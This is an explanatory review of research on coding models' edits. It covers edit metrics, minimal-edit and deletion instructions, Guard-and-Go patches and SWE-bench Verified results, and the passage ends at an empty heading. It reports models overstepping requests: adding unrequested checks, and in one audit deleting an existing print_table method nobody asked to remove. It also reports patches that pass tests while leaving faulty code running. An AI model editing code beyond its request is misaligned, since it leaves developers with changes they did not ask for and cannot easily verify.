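# Telling coding models to edit less, delete more or simplify: effects on edit size and correctness

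## How code edits are measured, and the three kinds of instruction

Large language models can edit existing code. A developer supplies a file and a request, such as a bug report, and the model returns a changed version of the file. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps, so it can make such changes across a whole project. The edited code often works, but it tends to contain more than the request needed, such as new conditions around old code, checks that nobody asked for, and lines that should have been deleted. Developers and researchers have therefore tried telling models to keep the change small, to delete code, or to simplify it. To find out whether such an instruction helps, they have to measure the size and shape of the edit and check whether the code still works.

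### Patches, line counts and tests

A patch, or diff, is the set of lines that an edit adds to and removes from existing code. A diff tool compares the old file with the new one, matches the lines that both contain in the same order, and marks every other line as removed or added. A line in which one character differs counts as one line removed and one line added, because the tool has no category for changed lines. A block that moves to another part of the file counts as removed in one place and added in the other.

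If an edit adds A lines and deletes D lines, the size of the patch is A + D. Net growth, A − D, is the change in the code's length. The share of added lines, A/(A+D), is 0 for an edit that only deletes, 0.5 for a line-for-line replacement, and 1 for an edit that only adds.

The plain ratio A/D is undefined when D is zero, so averaging it would mean leaving out patches that remove nothing, which are the clearest cases of adding and the kind at issue here. The ratio also changes sharply when D is small. Going from +30/−1 to +30/−2 halves it from 30 to 15, while the share of added lines falls only from 0.97 to 0.94. However, the share doesn't distinguish +1/−0 from +300/−0, which both score 1, and net growth is 0 for an edit that replaces 200 lines with 200 different ones. It is best to report the share and net growth together with the size of the edit.

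Tests cannot replace these measures, because they only compare the code's results on chosen inputs with the expected ones, and an unnecessary line can leave those results unchanged. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with one wrong boundary that needed a one-line correction (+1/−1). GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation, type conversion and resampling of a curve. Both versions passed the same five tests. The correction has a share of added lines of 0.5 and a net growth of 0, compared with 0.92 and 55 lines for GPT-5.4's patch.

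Tests can also pass when code that should have been deleted is still there. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issue reports from software projects, each with tests and the patch a human developer wrote. They selected the 69 tasks in which deletions make up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. For 34 of these, they were able to write an additional check that fails if a particular piece of code the developer removed is still there. The check reads the source text and does not run the program. Four recent models attempted each of the 34 tasks once. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, and only 57 (41.9%) also passed the added check.

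Not all of the 29 attempts that dropped out are bad repairs. The developer patch is one of several possible correct answers, and a different repair may keep the code in question for good reason. These tasks also involve far more deletion than the benchmark as a whole. Still, the comparison shows that passing the original tests is weak evidence that the old code is gone.

### Minimal-edit, deletion and simplicity instructions

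A minimal-edit instruction, which some authors call a preservation instruction, tells the model to keep the existing code and change only what is necessary. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues ended a request to fix a function with a single clause, "keep as much of the original code as possible". They also tried stricter versions, including a request for the smallest possible patch and a budget of three edited lines.

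A deletion instruction tells the model to remove code rather than disable it or work around it. A model can disable code, for instance, by turning it into a comment or placing it behind a condition that is never true. Ebrahimi and colleagues give no credit for either in their deletion benchmark.

A simplicity instruction tells the model to write the least code that meets the need, or to look for a simpler solution before adding any. It concerns the finished program, regardless of how much it differs from the original. A minimal-edit instruction concerns the size of that difference, and a deletion instruction concerns whether certain code is gone from the final program.

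Often all of them lead to the same patch, but not always. Take this function, which loads a data file and has a special branch of six lines for an old file format:

```python
def load(path):
    if path.endswith(".old"):
        text = read_text(path)
        rows = text.split(";")
        rows = drop_blank(rows)
        log("old format")
        return rows
    return parse(path)
```

Suppose that `parse` has learned to handle the old format, and the request is to send every file through it. One answer is to delete the six-line branch. Another is to insert a two-line guard above the branch, so that no file ever reaches it:

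```python
    if path.endswith(".old"):
        return parse(path)
```

The two versions return the same result for every path, so no ordinary test of the function's output can tell them apart. The line counts differ in every column:

| Patch | Added (A) | Deleted (D) | Size (A+D) | Share of added lines | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the branch | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Bypass it with a guard | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +2 |

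The guard is the better answer to "make the smallest diff" because its diff is two lines instead of six, but it is the wrong answer to "prefer deletion". Ebrahimi and colleagues use the term Guard-and-Go for this kind of patch, which keeps the code that the developer removed and adds a condition or bypass around it.

An instruction to simplify calls for removing the branch here, and possibly more. Without the branch, `load` only calls `parse`, so a model told to simplify could reasonably remove `load` too and change every place that uses it. That patch would be larger than either of the others, and possibly more than the developer wanted. We therefore need to know the instruction before judging a patch good or bad. A model that writes the guard when asked for the smallest diff has followed the instruction, so its patch is not evidence that it avoids deletion.

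### Excess edit distance

Line counts do not separate the necessary part of an edit from the rest. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to do so, now mainly of historical interest. It introduced CanItEdit, a set of 105 hand-written code-editing problems in Python, and measured ExcessCode, the fraction of changed lines that the test suite never runs, computed over edits that pass. ExcessCode needs no reference answer, but it does not count needless lines that the tests happen to run, such as defensive checks at the top of a function, which run on every call.

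Zhu and colleagues took another route and built tasks in which the necessary change is known in advance. They started from 400 Python problems with working solutions and tests, put one or two small bugs into each solution (turning `<` into `<=`, say, or shifting a list index by one), and kept the cases in which the tests then failed. Undoing the bug is the reference fix. In half of the tasks it changes a single token, a token being one keyword, name, operator or similar unit of code. Excess edit distance is then

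E = d(model, buggy) − d(fix, buggy)

where d(X, Y) is the token edit distance between two versions of the function divided by the token count of the longer one. The token edit distance (Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other. Before counting, the researchers strip out comments and differences of formatting. Subtracting the second term means that the model pays nothing for a change as large as the bug required.

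The average function in this benchmark has about 110 tokens. If the fix replaces one of them, d(fix, buggy) is 1/110, or 0.009. If the model replaces 30, d(model, buggy) is 30/110, or 0.273. The excess is 29/110, or about 0.26, so the model changed roughly a quarter of the function beyond what was needed to fix the bug.

Insertions score a little lower than replacements. A model that corrects one token and inserts 29 new ones has also made 30 token edits, but its version is 139 tokens long, so d(model, buggy) is 30/139 and the excess is 0.21. A repair that doubles the length of the function by adding code scores only about 0.5. The measure therefore somewhat understates edits that add code, which is a reason to read it alongside the line counts.

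The measure also depends on the reference fix being small. In the `load` example, the buggy function body has 39 tokens. Deleting the branch removes 34 of them, a distance of 0.87, while adding the guard brings the total to 52, a distance of 0.25. With the deletion as reference, the guard gets an excess of −0.62, so it scores as a much tidier repair than the correct one. This happens because the formula rewards closeness to the old code, and here the correct fix deletes most of it. Zhu and colleagues study only local bug repair, where the problem rarely arises.

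A model that returns the buggy function unchanged would also score slightly below zero. The researchers therefore compute the excess only over repairs that pass the tests, and they also report Pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's single answer passes all the tests. As a result, the averages for two models that pass different tasks cover different sets of functions, and a weak model's average may cover only a few easy repairs.

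Zhu and colleagues show that CodeBLEU, a common similarity score for generated code, is a misleading measure of edit size because it gives weight to runs of matching tokens. In two examples, o4-mini fixed the bug and renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote entire statements. CodeBLEU rated the rewrite as the smaller edit because the renaming had broken up more of the matching runs. The choice of tokens over lines matters less. When the researchers recomputed the excess for 1,123 correct repairs with a line-based distance and with one based on the syntax tree (the parsed structure of the program), each had a rank correlation of about 0.91 with the token measure.

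### Added cognitive complexity

A short patch can still make code harder to follow. Cognitive complexity is a score for the difficulty of a function's control flow, the order in which its steps run. Campbell, in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, sets out the rules for SonarSource, a maker of code-checking tools. Each structure that breaks the top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop or an `if`, adds one point, plus one more for every level of nesting around it. Shorthand that makes code easier to read adds nothing. A short nested loop scores as follows:

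```python
for row in table:          # +1
    for cell in row:       # +2
        if cell is None:   # +3
            missing += 1
```

The total is 6, but the same three structures would score 3 if they were placed one after another instead of nested. Campbell contrasts this measure with the older cyclomatic complexity, which in effect counts the test cases a function needs. A nested loop that sums prime numbers and a plain list of cases that returns one of three phrases both score 4 on the older measure, but on the new one the loop scores 7 and the list scores 1.

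Added cognitive complexity is the score of the model's version minus the score of the reference fix. An unrequested check adds one point in front of the loop above and three points inside the inner loop. Unlike excess edit distance, this measure gives the right result on the `load` example. The version without the branch scores 0, and the version with the guard scores 2, one point for each `if`.

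The evidence that the score tracks understanding is decent but partial. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) pooled about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 code snippets from ten earlier studies. Higher scores were associated with longer reading times and worse ratings of understandability, but the results were mixed on whether people answered questions about the code correctly.

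### Agreement with developers' judgments

Zhu and colleagues also compared both measures with developers' judgments. Three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, reviewed the same 100 pairs of patches. Both patches in a pair repaired the same buggy program and passed its tests. Without seeing the models' names or the scores, the developers chose which patch in each pair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code.

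When most of the developers preferred one patch, excess edit distance favored the same patch 94.8% of the time on ease of review and 96.9% of the time on faithfulness. Added cognitive complexity agreed with the majority in 72.7% and 69.2% of cases, excluding pairs in which both patches had the same complexity. Chance agreement would be about half. For edit distance, the result on ease of review is more informative, because the formula itself measures something close to faithfulness to the original. The study is small, and the three developers knew the researchers but were not part of their group.

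A high excess edit distance doesn't always mean that a repair contains needless edits. In a separate check, one annotator reviewed 100 passing repairs with high scores and found needless edits in 79 of them. Another 17 were legitimate alternative fixes that differed more from the buggy code, and four were unclear. An error of that size can be acceptable in averages over hundreds of repairs, but judging a single patch still requires someone to read it.

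## What a response to an instruction can show about habit and ability

Suppose a model replaces 30 tokens of a function to fix a bug that needed a one-token change. It may have been able to make the smaller fix but rewrote more out of habit, or it may be unable to make such a precise fix reliably. The habit would be a disposition, which is something a model does by default although it can do otherwise. The inability would be a capability limit, which is something a model fails to do reliably even when the request is clear and it has the information it needs. A sentence in the prompt may be enough to correct a disposition, but a capability limit calls for further training or a better model.

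To tell habit from ability, researchers can give a model the same tasks twice, once with a plain request and once with an added instruction such as "keep the change small". They then compare the size of the edits and the share that pass the tests.

### Four outcomes of adding an instruction

| Edit size | Correctness | Most direct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | Holds | The large edits were a default |
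| Shrinks | Falls | The model finds small edits hard to get right |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model ignored the instruction, lacked information or had nothing left to cut |
| Fewer lines, same amount of code | Holds | The compliance is superficial |

If an instruction makes a model's edits smaller without making them less correct, that is strong evidence that the larger edits were a default habit rather than a limit on its ability. An instruction doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model must already have had any skill the smaller edits required.

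If a model told to edit less makes smaller edits that are less often correct, it may be bad at small edits, but this inference holds only if a small correct edit exists. If a bug needs twelve changed lines and the prompt allows three, even a perfect programmer would fail. Tasks with a known small fix, such as those that Zhu and colleagues built, avoid this problem.

A result is hardest to interpret when the instruction changes neither edit size nor correctness. The model may have ignored the instruction, which researchers can test by making it stricter, for instance by setting a limit of three edited lines. It may also have lacked information, which they can test by telling it where the code is. In the deletion tasks of Ebrahimi and colleagues, banning workarounds changed the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, whereas supplying the exact lines to remove raised it by at least 6.5.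 A third possibility is that the model's edits were already close to the reference fix under the plain request, so there was little to shrink.

Superficial compliance is easiest to see in an example. These five lines fill in two missing values and return part of a list:

```python
if rows is None:
    rows = []
if limit is None:
    limit = 100
return rows[:limit]
```

A model told to use fewer lines could write this instead:

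```python
return (rows if rows is not None else [])[:limit if limit is not None else 100]
```

The line count falls from five to one, but both versions have 23 tokens and make the same two checks. Most people would find the single line harder to read, yet a study that counted only lines would score the change as a large improvement.

Averages over many tasks can also mix these outcomes. A model may over-edit easy bugs out of habit and hard ones because it can't locate the fault. The instruction would then shrink the easy repairs and break some of the hard ones, and the averages would look like a milder version of the second row. Comparing the two prompts task by task helps separate these effects.

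### What it takes to have an ability

This inference depends heavily on what "can" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Their use of "tries" implies nothing about intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task.

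They also suggest testing this by checking whether the output changes when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters to the task. If a model is adding when asked for 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. For code repair, moving the bug to another line should move the edit, but rewording the request should not.

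On this account, one prompt under which a model reliably makes small correct repairs is enough to show that it can make them. Failure under one prompt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another prompt might have worked. A large rewrite in response to a plain request to repair a function is weaker still, because the model wasn't attempting to keep the change small.

Prompts can separately affect whether a model attempts a task and how often its attempts succeed. Harding and Sharadin regard worked examples in a prompt partly as a way of getting the model to attempt the intended task, and step-by-step reasoning as a way of making its attempts succeed more often. A minimal-edit instruction is mainly meant to get the model to attempt a small edit, whereas pointing to the faulty line makes a successful fix more likely.

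Some prompts give away so much of the answer that a correct response is not evidence of the ability being tested. If the prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, its correct answer to 23 + 34 doesn't show that it can add. A prompt that lists the exact lines to delete is less extreme, but success still shows only that the model can carry out a deletion, not whether it can find the code that should go. A developer who doesn't know where the obsolete code is needs a model that can find it.

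Harding and Sharadin's account is difficult to apply to deletion. They propose discarding outputs that are not attempts before measuring success. Suppose a model, asked to delete an old branch, inserts a guard above it. If the guard is not an attempt at deletion, the evaluator discards it, and a model that rarely deletes could still get a high score for its ability to delete. If the guard is a failed attempt, the same model gets a low score. Behavior alone may not show whether the guard was an attempt. It is therefore better to report both how often the model removes anything and how often its removals are correct.

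### Other explanations for the same result

An instruction may help because it contains a hint. "Keep as much of the original code as possible" implies that most of the original code is fine. In a benchmark where half of the bugs involve a single token, a model can use that hint to search for one wrong operator instead of reconsidering the whole function. A higher pass rate would then partly reflect an easier task. One control is to give only the hint, by telling the model that the bug is small without restricting its edits. Another is to include tasks whose correct fix is large, where the hint would be false.

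The average edit size usually covers only passing answers, so an instruction can also change the average by changing which answers pass. For example, a model given a plain request might pass 80 of 100 tasks, with an excess edit distance of 0.05 on each of 60 easy tasks and 0.45 on each of 20 hard ones, for an average of 0.15. If the model makes the same 60 easy repairs with the instruction but fails every hard task, the average drops by two thirds, to 0.05, even though no successful repair got smaller.

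Reporting Pass@1 next to the average would reveal the problem in this example, but not in every case. The model could pass 80 tasks under each prompt, but not the same 80. Comparing edit sizes only on tasks the model solves under both prompts removes the problem, but leaves out the tasks where the instruction changed whether the model passed.

Then there is the question of what "correctness holds" means. Tests can miss code that should have gone, as the retained deletions in SWE-bench Verified showed. They can equally miss code that should have stayed:

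```python
def read_port(text):
    try:
        return int(text)
    except ValueError:
        return 8080
```

A model told to simplify could reduce the body to `return int(text)`. The code would pass tests that supply only valid numbers, but the program would crash if someone left the setting blank. From those tests, the instruction would seem to have corrected a habit of unnecessary caution. Tests of unusual inputs would show that the code had become less correct.

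Testing one phrasing of an instruction doesn't show how a model will respond to others. "Make a minimal change" might work where "do not refactor" fails, and adding any sentence, even an irrelevant one, might alter the output a little. A careful experiment would use several phrasings of the same request, plus an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control. If only one phrasing works, that still shows the model has the ability, but it is poor evidence that developers can rely on such instructions.

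### The reminder that removal is free

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), Adams, Converse and colleagues reported eight experiments on how people change objects, ideas and situations. They found that people tend to look for things to add and so overlook useful removals.

In one experiment, participants had to stabilize a Lego roof that rested on a single block, which stood on a wide base. According to Scientific American, they earned $1 for completing the task and paid 10 cents for each block they added, but could remove blocks for free. The best solution was to remove the single block so that the roof rested on the base.

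The researchers told one group only that each added piece cost 10 cents, and told the other group the same thing plus "but removing pieces is free". Without the reminder, 40 of 98 people (41%) removed the block, and with it, 60 of 99 (61%) did, according to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 34 points.

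In an interview with the University of Virginia, Adams explained the purpose of the reminder. People who added blocks might not have thought of removing one, or might have thought of it and judged that adding was safer or better. The reminder changed neither the payments nor how easy the block was to remove. Someone who had already considered and rejected removal had little reason to switch, so the increase in removals suggests that some people had not thought of it, which in a model would be called a default rather than a capability limit.

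The reminder may have done more than bring removal to mind, though. It also made clear that removal was allowed and free. Some people in the other group may have doubted this, since the sentence both groups heard mentioned adding but not removing. This hint problem is less able to explain other results in the paper. Adams and colleagues also found that people were less likely to spot a good removal when they had one chance at the problem instead of several, or when a second task, which had no bearing on what the rules allowed, occupied their attention.

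The finding has held up reasonably well. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) notes that Fillon and colleagues repeated three of the eight experiments in 2022 and confirmed the bias. The results on how the request is worded are less settled. *Influence of Solution Efficiency and Valence of Instruction on Additive and Subtractive Solution Strategies* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Adams and colleagues found no difference between asking people to improve something and asking them to make it worse, while Fillon and colleagues found fewer removals when the goal was improvement. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Juvrud and colleagues as replicating the bias only "to a lesser extent".

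### Adding and removing by language models outside code

Santagata and De Nobili gave similar puzzles to language models that are now more than two years old. In one, the model had to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, so both "abba" and "bb" were correct. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B added a letter in 97.85% of the answers the researchers kept. On "abab", it added a letter only about 67% of the time.

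Here the prompt named both options, and the researchers tested both orders, "add or remove" and "remove or add". Unlike the people in the Lego experiment who got no reminder, the models were told they could remove, but they still mostly added. Since both answers were equally good, adding was not a mistake, and the result doesn't show whether the models could have removed a letter on request. The researchers did not test a prompt that asked only for removal, which would have tested that ability directly.

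A second puzzle asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to make two Lego towers of five and four bricks equally tall with the fewest pieces. The researchers discarded 365 of its 1,000 answers as wrong or illogical, and 76.38% of the remaining answers added a brick. Out of all 1,000, the model correctly added a brick in 48.5% and correctly removed one in 15%. The preference for adding is still clear, but the model did neither correctly in more than a third of its answers.

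The preference also varied widely between models and tasks. Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller version of the Llama model above, removed a brick in 98.1% of its valid answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet added in every answer to both puzzles. But when asked how it would change a ham and cheese sandwich that also contained banana, it removed an ingredient and made no other change in 99.9% of its answers, so it could evidently propose a removal when something was plainly out of place. When asked to improve a soup recipe with 5 or 15 ingredients, it added ingredients and removed none. With 50 ingredients, it did this in only 2.5% of answers and usually combined additions with removals. Because the default depends this much on the starting material, it may not carry over from puzzles to code, or from a short function to a long file.

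Uhler and colleagues tested whether the wording of an instruction affects how often people and GPT-4 add rather than remove. Their four experiments included 588 people in the United States and 680 runs of the model. One task was to edit a summary. The other was to make a four-by-four grid of filled and empty squares, written out as text, symmetrical by switching as few squares as possible. Filling a square counted as adding and emptying one counted as removing. GPT-4 added more often than people did, and it added more often when told to "improve" the material than when given a neutral verb such as "edit".

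Changing one verb therefore shifted how often GPT-4 added. This did not happen with every model and task. In tests by Santagata and De Nobili, GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened 98.4% of its own summaries when asked to improve them. Still, a coding experiment that asks a model to "improve" a function may have a different baseline from one that asks it to "edit" the function, even without any instruction about size.

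Uhler and colleagues also varied which solution was shorter. People added less when removal took fewer steps than addition. GPT-4 did the opposite, showing a strong preference for adding in those cases. This could be a habit, but GPT-4 may also have failed to work out which solution was shorter in the grid task, since Uhler and colleagues note that its performance on spatial tasks was highly variable. Asking it to find both solutions and count the switches in each would help to separate a preference for adding from an inability to compare the two.

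## What submitted patches show when no such instruction is given

The puzzles and recipes don't show what models do by default when they edit real code. The patches that coding agents have submitted to SWE-bench Verified are good evidence of this, because the tasks don't include instructions to delete code, and each comes with a human developer's patch for comparison.

Ebrahimi and colleagues studied submissions from July to November 2025 by five models: GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Salesforce SAGE. All of the submissions used OpenHands, a framework that lets a model work as a coding agent. Using one framework matters because the framework affects the patch even when the model stays the same. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared frameworks running the same models. SWE-Agent produced longer patches spread over more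 files, partly because it added tests. Agentless produced short single-file patches that were closer to the developers' own.

### Deletion recall

A reference deletion is a line that the developer's patch removes from a non-test Python file. The researchers don't count lines that the patch puts back in the same function, class or module, since those lines only moved. Of the 500 tasks, 377 have at least one reference deletion. A model matches a reference deletion only if it removes the same line at the same place in the same file.

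Deletion recall is the share of reference deletions that the model also made:

R = |G ∩ M| / |G|

Here G is the set of reference deletions for a task, meaning the lines the developer deleted, and M is the set of lines the model deleted. Recall is the share of the developer's deletions that the model also made, and deletion precision is the share of the model's deletions that match the developer's. If the developer deleted four lines, and the model deleted three of them plus two others, recall is 3/4 and deletion precision is 3/5. The researchers average recall over tasks, so a task with one reference deletion counts as much as a task with twenty.

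The comparison covered only tasks that all five models solved or all five failed. On the 197 solved tasks, average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Opus 4.5. On the 57 failed tasks, it ranged from 19.8% to 30.4%, though those tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to deletion.

Recall varied widely across solved tasks. Median recall was 100% for every model, so on at least half of the tasks the model deleted all the code the developer deleted. In the lowest quarter of tasks, recall was no higher than 20% to 39%, depending on the model. Most of the shortfall in average recall therefore comes from tasks where the model kept most of the code the developer deleted.

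The models usually found the right file but often failed to delete the right lines. They edited the file containing the deletion for 92.5% to 94.4% of the reference deletions, edited the surrounding function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%, and removed the exact line for only 44.6% to 51.6%. Roughly half of the deletions they missed in files they edited were in a function, class or module they never touched, and the rest were in one they edited while keeping the line. The exact-line figures are lower than the average recall because they count every line equally, which gives more weight to tasks with large deletions, and the models evidently reproduced a smaller share of those deletions.

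Low recall is weaker evidence that the models were reluctant to delete than it may seem. A line that the developer only reworded can count as a reference deletion, and a model that fixed the bug on a neighboring line gets no credit. The models also deleted lines that the developers kept. Their average precision on the solved tasks was 66.2% to 74.3%, about as high as their recall, as we would expect if they often deleted about as many lines as the developers, but different ones. Each task had only one human patch, so we don't know how closely two developers would have agreed.

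### Guard-and-Go patches

What the models wrote around the retained code is more informative. Suppose a user reports that a function for reading the port number from a web address crashes when the address has no port. It should return 80 instead.

```python
def port(url):
    return int(url.split(":")[-1])
```

A developer might replace the faulty line with a call to Python's own address parser:

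```python
def port(url):
    return urlsplit(url).port or 80
```

A Guard-and-Go patch keeps the line and handles the reported case separately:

```python
def port(url):
    if url.count(":") < 2:
        return 80
    return int(url.split(":")[-1])
```

Both repairs pass a test of the reported bug and a test of the old behavior, returning 80 for `http://example.org` and 8080 for `http://example.org:8080`. But the guarded version, which has a deletion recall of 0, still crashes on `http://example.org:8080/index` because the old line tries to turn `8080/index` into a number.

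Ebrahimi and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,358 of the submitted patches by strategy, and rejected any label that the model could not support with lines from the patches.

| Strategy | Patches | Pass rate | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace most of the code the developer removed | 1,197 | 85.2% | 59.9% |
| Guard-and-Go | 684 | 72.2% | 29.0% |
| Address the issue elsewhere | 477 | 39.6% | 11.1% |

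The 29.0% figure is rough. Only 377 tasks have a reference deletion, and five models can produce at most 1,885 patches for them, so at least 473 of the sorted patches must belong to other tasks. In those tasks, it is less clear what code the developer "removed".

The researchers also identified ten forms of Guard-and-Go and labeled 550 of the 684 patches with one of them. In the most common form, used in 221 of those 550 patches (40.2%), the guard handles the reported case and the old code still runs for every other input, as in the `port` example. Another 95 patches add a branch for one category of input, 60 return a default value when something the code needs is missing, and 43 catch errors from the old code and return a default. Only 10 make the old code unreachable, as the guard in the `load` example does. One of the researchers checked 50 of these labels against the patches and agreed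 with all of them.

Of the Guard-and-Go patches that passed, 61.1% were larger than the developer's patch, and the median patch was 1.67 times the size of the developer's. The share of larger patches varied widely by model, from 97.8% for GLM-4.6 and 81.5% for Kimi K2 to 50.0% for SAGE, 48.3% for GPT-5 and 33.0% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's Guard-and-Go patches were smaller than the developer's more often than they were larger. Keeping old code therefore doesn't always make a patch big, and telling a model like Opus 4.5 to make the smallest change might encourage Guard-and-Go patches.

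### Checks that fail if the old code remains

The five submissions all predate December 2025. For the 34 tasks to which they added a check for leftover code, Ebrahimi and colleagues used four models from 2026. Every model lost a similar number of tasks to the check:

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also passed the added check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 34 | 14 of 34 |
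| GLM-5.2 | 26 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 of 34 | 10 of 34 |

Losses of six to eight tasks are too close together to rank the models, but they do show that the behavior continued into 2026.

The researchers grouped the deleted lines into units, such as a condition, a function call or a whole block, and picked the most important unit in each of 63 tasks. Their scoring favored code that controls which steps run and code related to the bug report. Existing tests already covered 24 of the 63 units. The researchers tried to write checks for the other 39 and succeeded for 34. The overall 21-percentage-point drop in the success rate therefore applies to tasks where the original tests did not cover the chosen deletion, and it would probably be smaller across all 63.

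Some of the 29 patches that failed only the added check may still be valid repairs. This is most plausible for live fallbacks, because a cautious programmer may have good reason to leave behavior unchanged for inputs that nobody complained about.

The claim that models often keep code that developers chose to remove doesn't depend on whose repair was better, so that possibility does little to weaken it. There is also some evidence that guards are not as good. In the earlier submissions, 27.8% of Guard-and-Go patches failed the original tests, compared with 14.8% of patches that removed or replaced the code. Harder tasks may explain part of this gap, since a model that doesn't understand a bug may be more likely to work around it.

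A better test would compare how the two versions behave. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests to expose differences in behavior between two patches. Running it on the 29 patches would help separate harmless alternatives from repairs that still mishandle some inputs. It would not show whether the models could have deleted the code on request. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined that ability with a separate benchmark, CanItDelete.

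### Why tests miss retained code

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, undid the code changes in developers' SWE-bench Verified patches one block at a time and reran the tests. For 33% of the blocks, the tests still passed without the change. Undoing a deletion restores the old code, so a model that never deleted that code could also pass.

Benchmarks for smaller edits have related gaps. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) audited CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, a set of 108 editing problems drawn from developers' everyday requests to a coding assistant. Both researchers also worked on the deletion study, so the audit is not independent support for it. The median EDIT-Bench problem has four tests, and the tests run a median of 40% of the file's code. In 39 problems, the tests run less than three quarters of the edited code, and 59%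 of those test suites would miss changes outside the requested region. In one problem, the tests count one type of neural network layer, so a coding model that adds the layers correctly but also changes other layers' settings still passes.

CanItEdit has stronger tests, with a median of 13 per problem, and they run almost every line of the reference solutions. But that coverage is only weak evidence of how well they test any extra lines in a model's version.

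Models that keep obsolete code in some tasks can delete useful code in others. When one EDIT-Bench problem asked for a new `save_table` method, 5 of the 12 models in Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur's audit removed the existing `print_table` method, although the request didn't call for it.

### The state of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name the issue doesn't mention, and others checked for features the issue doesn't describe.

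These flaws make it hard to interpret the 57 tasks that all five models failed. The tests may have wrongly rejected some good repairs, so the low deletion recall on those tasks is not clear evidence that the patches failed because they deleted too little. The 197 solved tasks are less affected by this problem, because all five models passed the tests.

The second reason was contamination, meaning models had seen benchmark problems or their solutions during training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the developer's patch or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. These models included Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest deletion recall of the five models above. In one task from the Python astronomy library Astropy, the developer's patch deletes a short block of code. Given the task's identifier and a description of the change, but not the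 patch, Opus 4.5 named the file and method and reproduced the block.

A model that has learned a developer's patch can reproduce its deletions, so contamination would tend to raise deletion recall. Recall on unfamiliar code may therefore be lower than 65% to 72%, and Opus 4.5's small lead may come partly from memorized patches. Contamination is a poor explanation for why models keep code that developers removed, since learning the developers' patches should make a model's patches more like theirs.

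### What the extra lines contain

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, report that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the developers', and argue that this makes them harder to verify. The length alone doesn't show that the code is bloated, because much of the extra may be in test files. Goel and colleagues examined 6,728 passing patches by 18 models, all using the GitHub Copilot CLI agent, and found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files.

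The researchers counted an edit as extra if it changed a test file or if undoing it left the benchmark's tests passing. By that definition, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code and 13% were documentation. The rest were comments and formatting. A reviewer may welcome additional tests, but Wang and colleagues point out that when a model writes both the code and the tests, someone has to check that the tests capture what the user wanted.

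On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. A stricter measure, which also considers whether a block changes behavior in the same way as the developer's patch, puts the agents 4.5 percentage points behind the developers. This measure probably favors the developers because it uses their patches as the standard. In the researchers' tests, 89% of the unneeded blocks changed the program's behavior, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on some inputs.

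These results are compatible with those of the deletion study because they measure something different. Goel and colleagues undo only changes that the agent made, so they don't test old code that it left alone. In the `port` example, removing the guard would bring back the reported crash, so the guard counts as needed. The patch gets a perfect score even though the faulty old line is still there. Agents can therefore write little unneeded code and still keep old code that a developer would delete.

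If unneeded code came mainly from a lack of skill rather than from habit, models that solve more tasks should leave less of it. In the study, the share of needed code had almost no relationship with the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified (a rank correlation of −0.10). On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. These results lean toward habit, but the models differ in many other ways, and the more successful ones may have solved harder tasks that call for larger patches. Very little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Agents wrote 83% of it while making the fix itself, and only about 4% while exploring or debugging.

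### What maintainers reject

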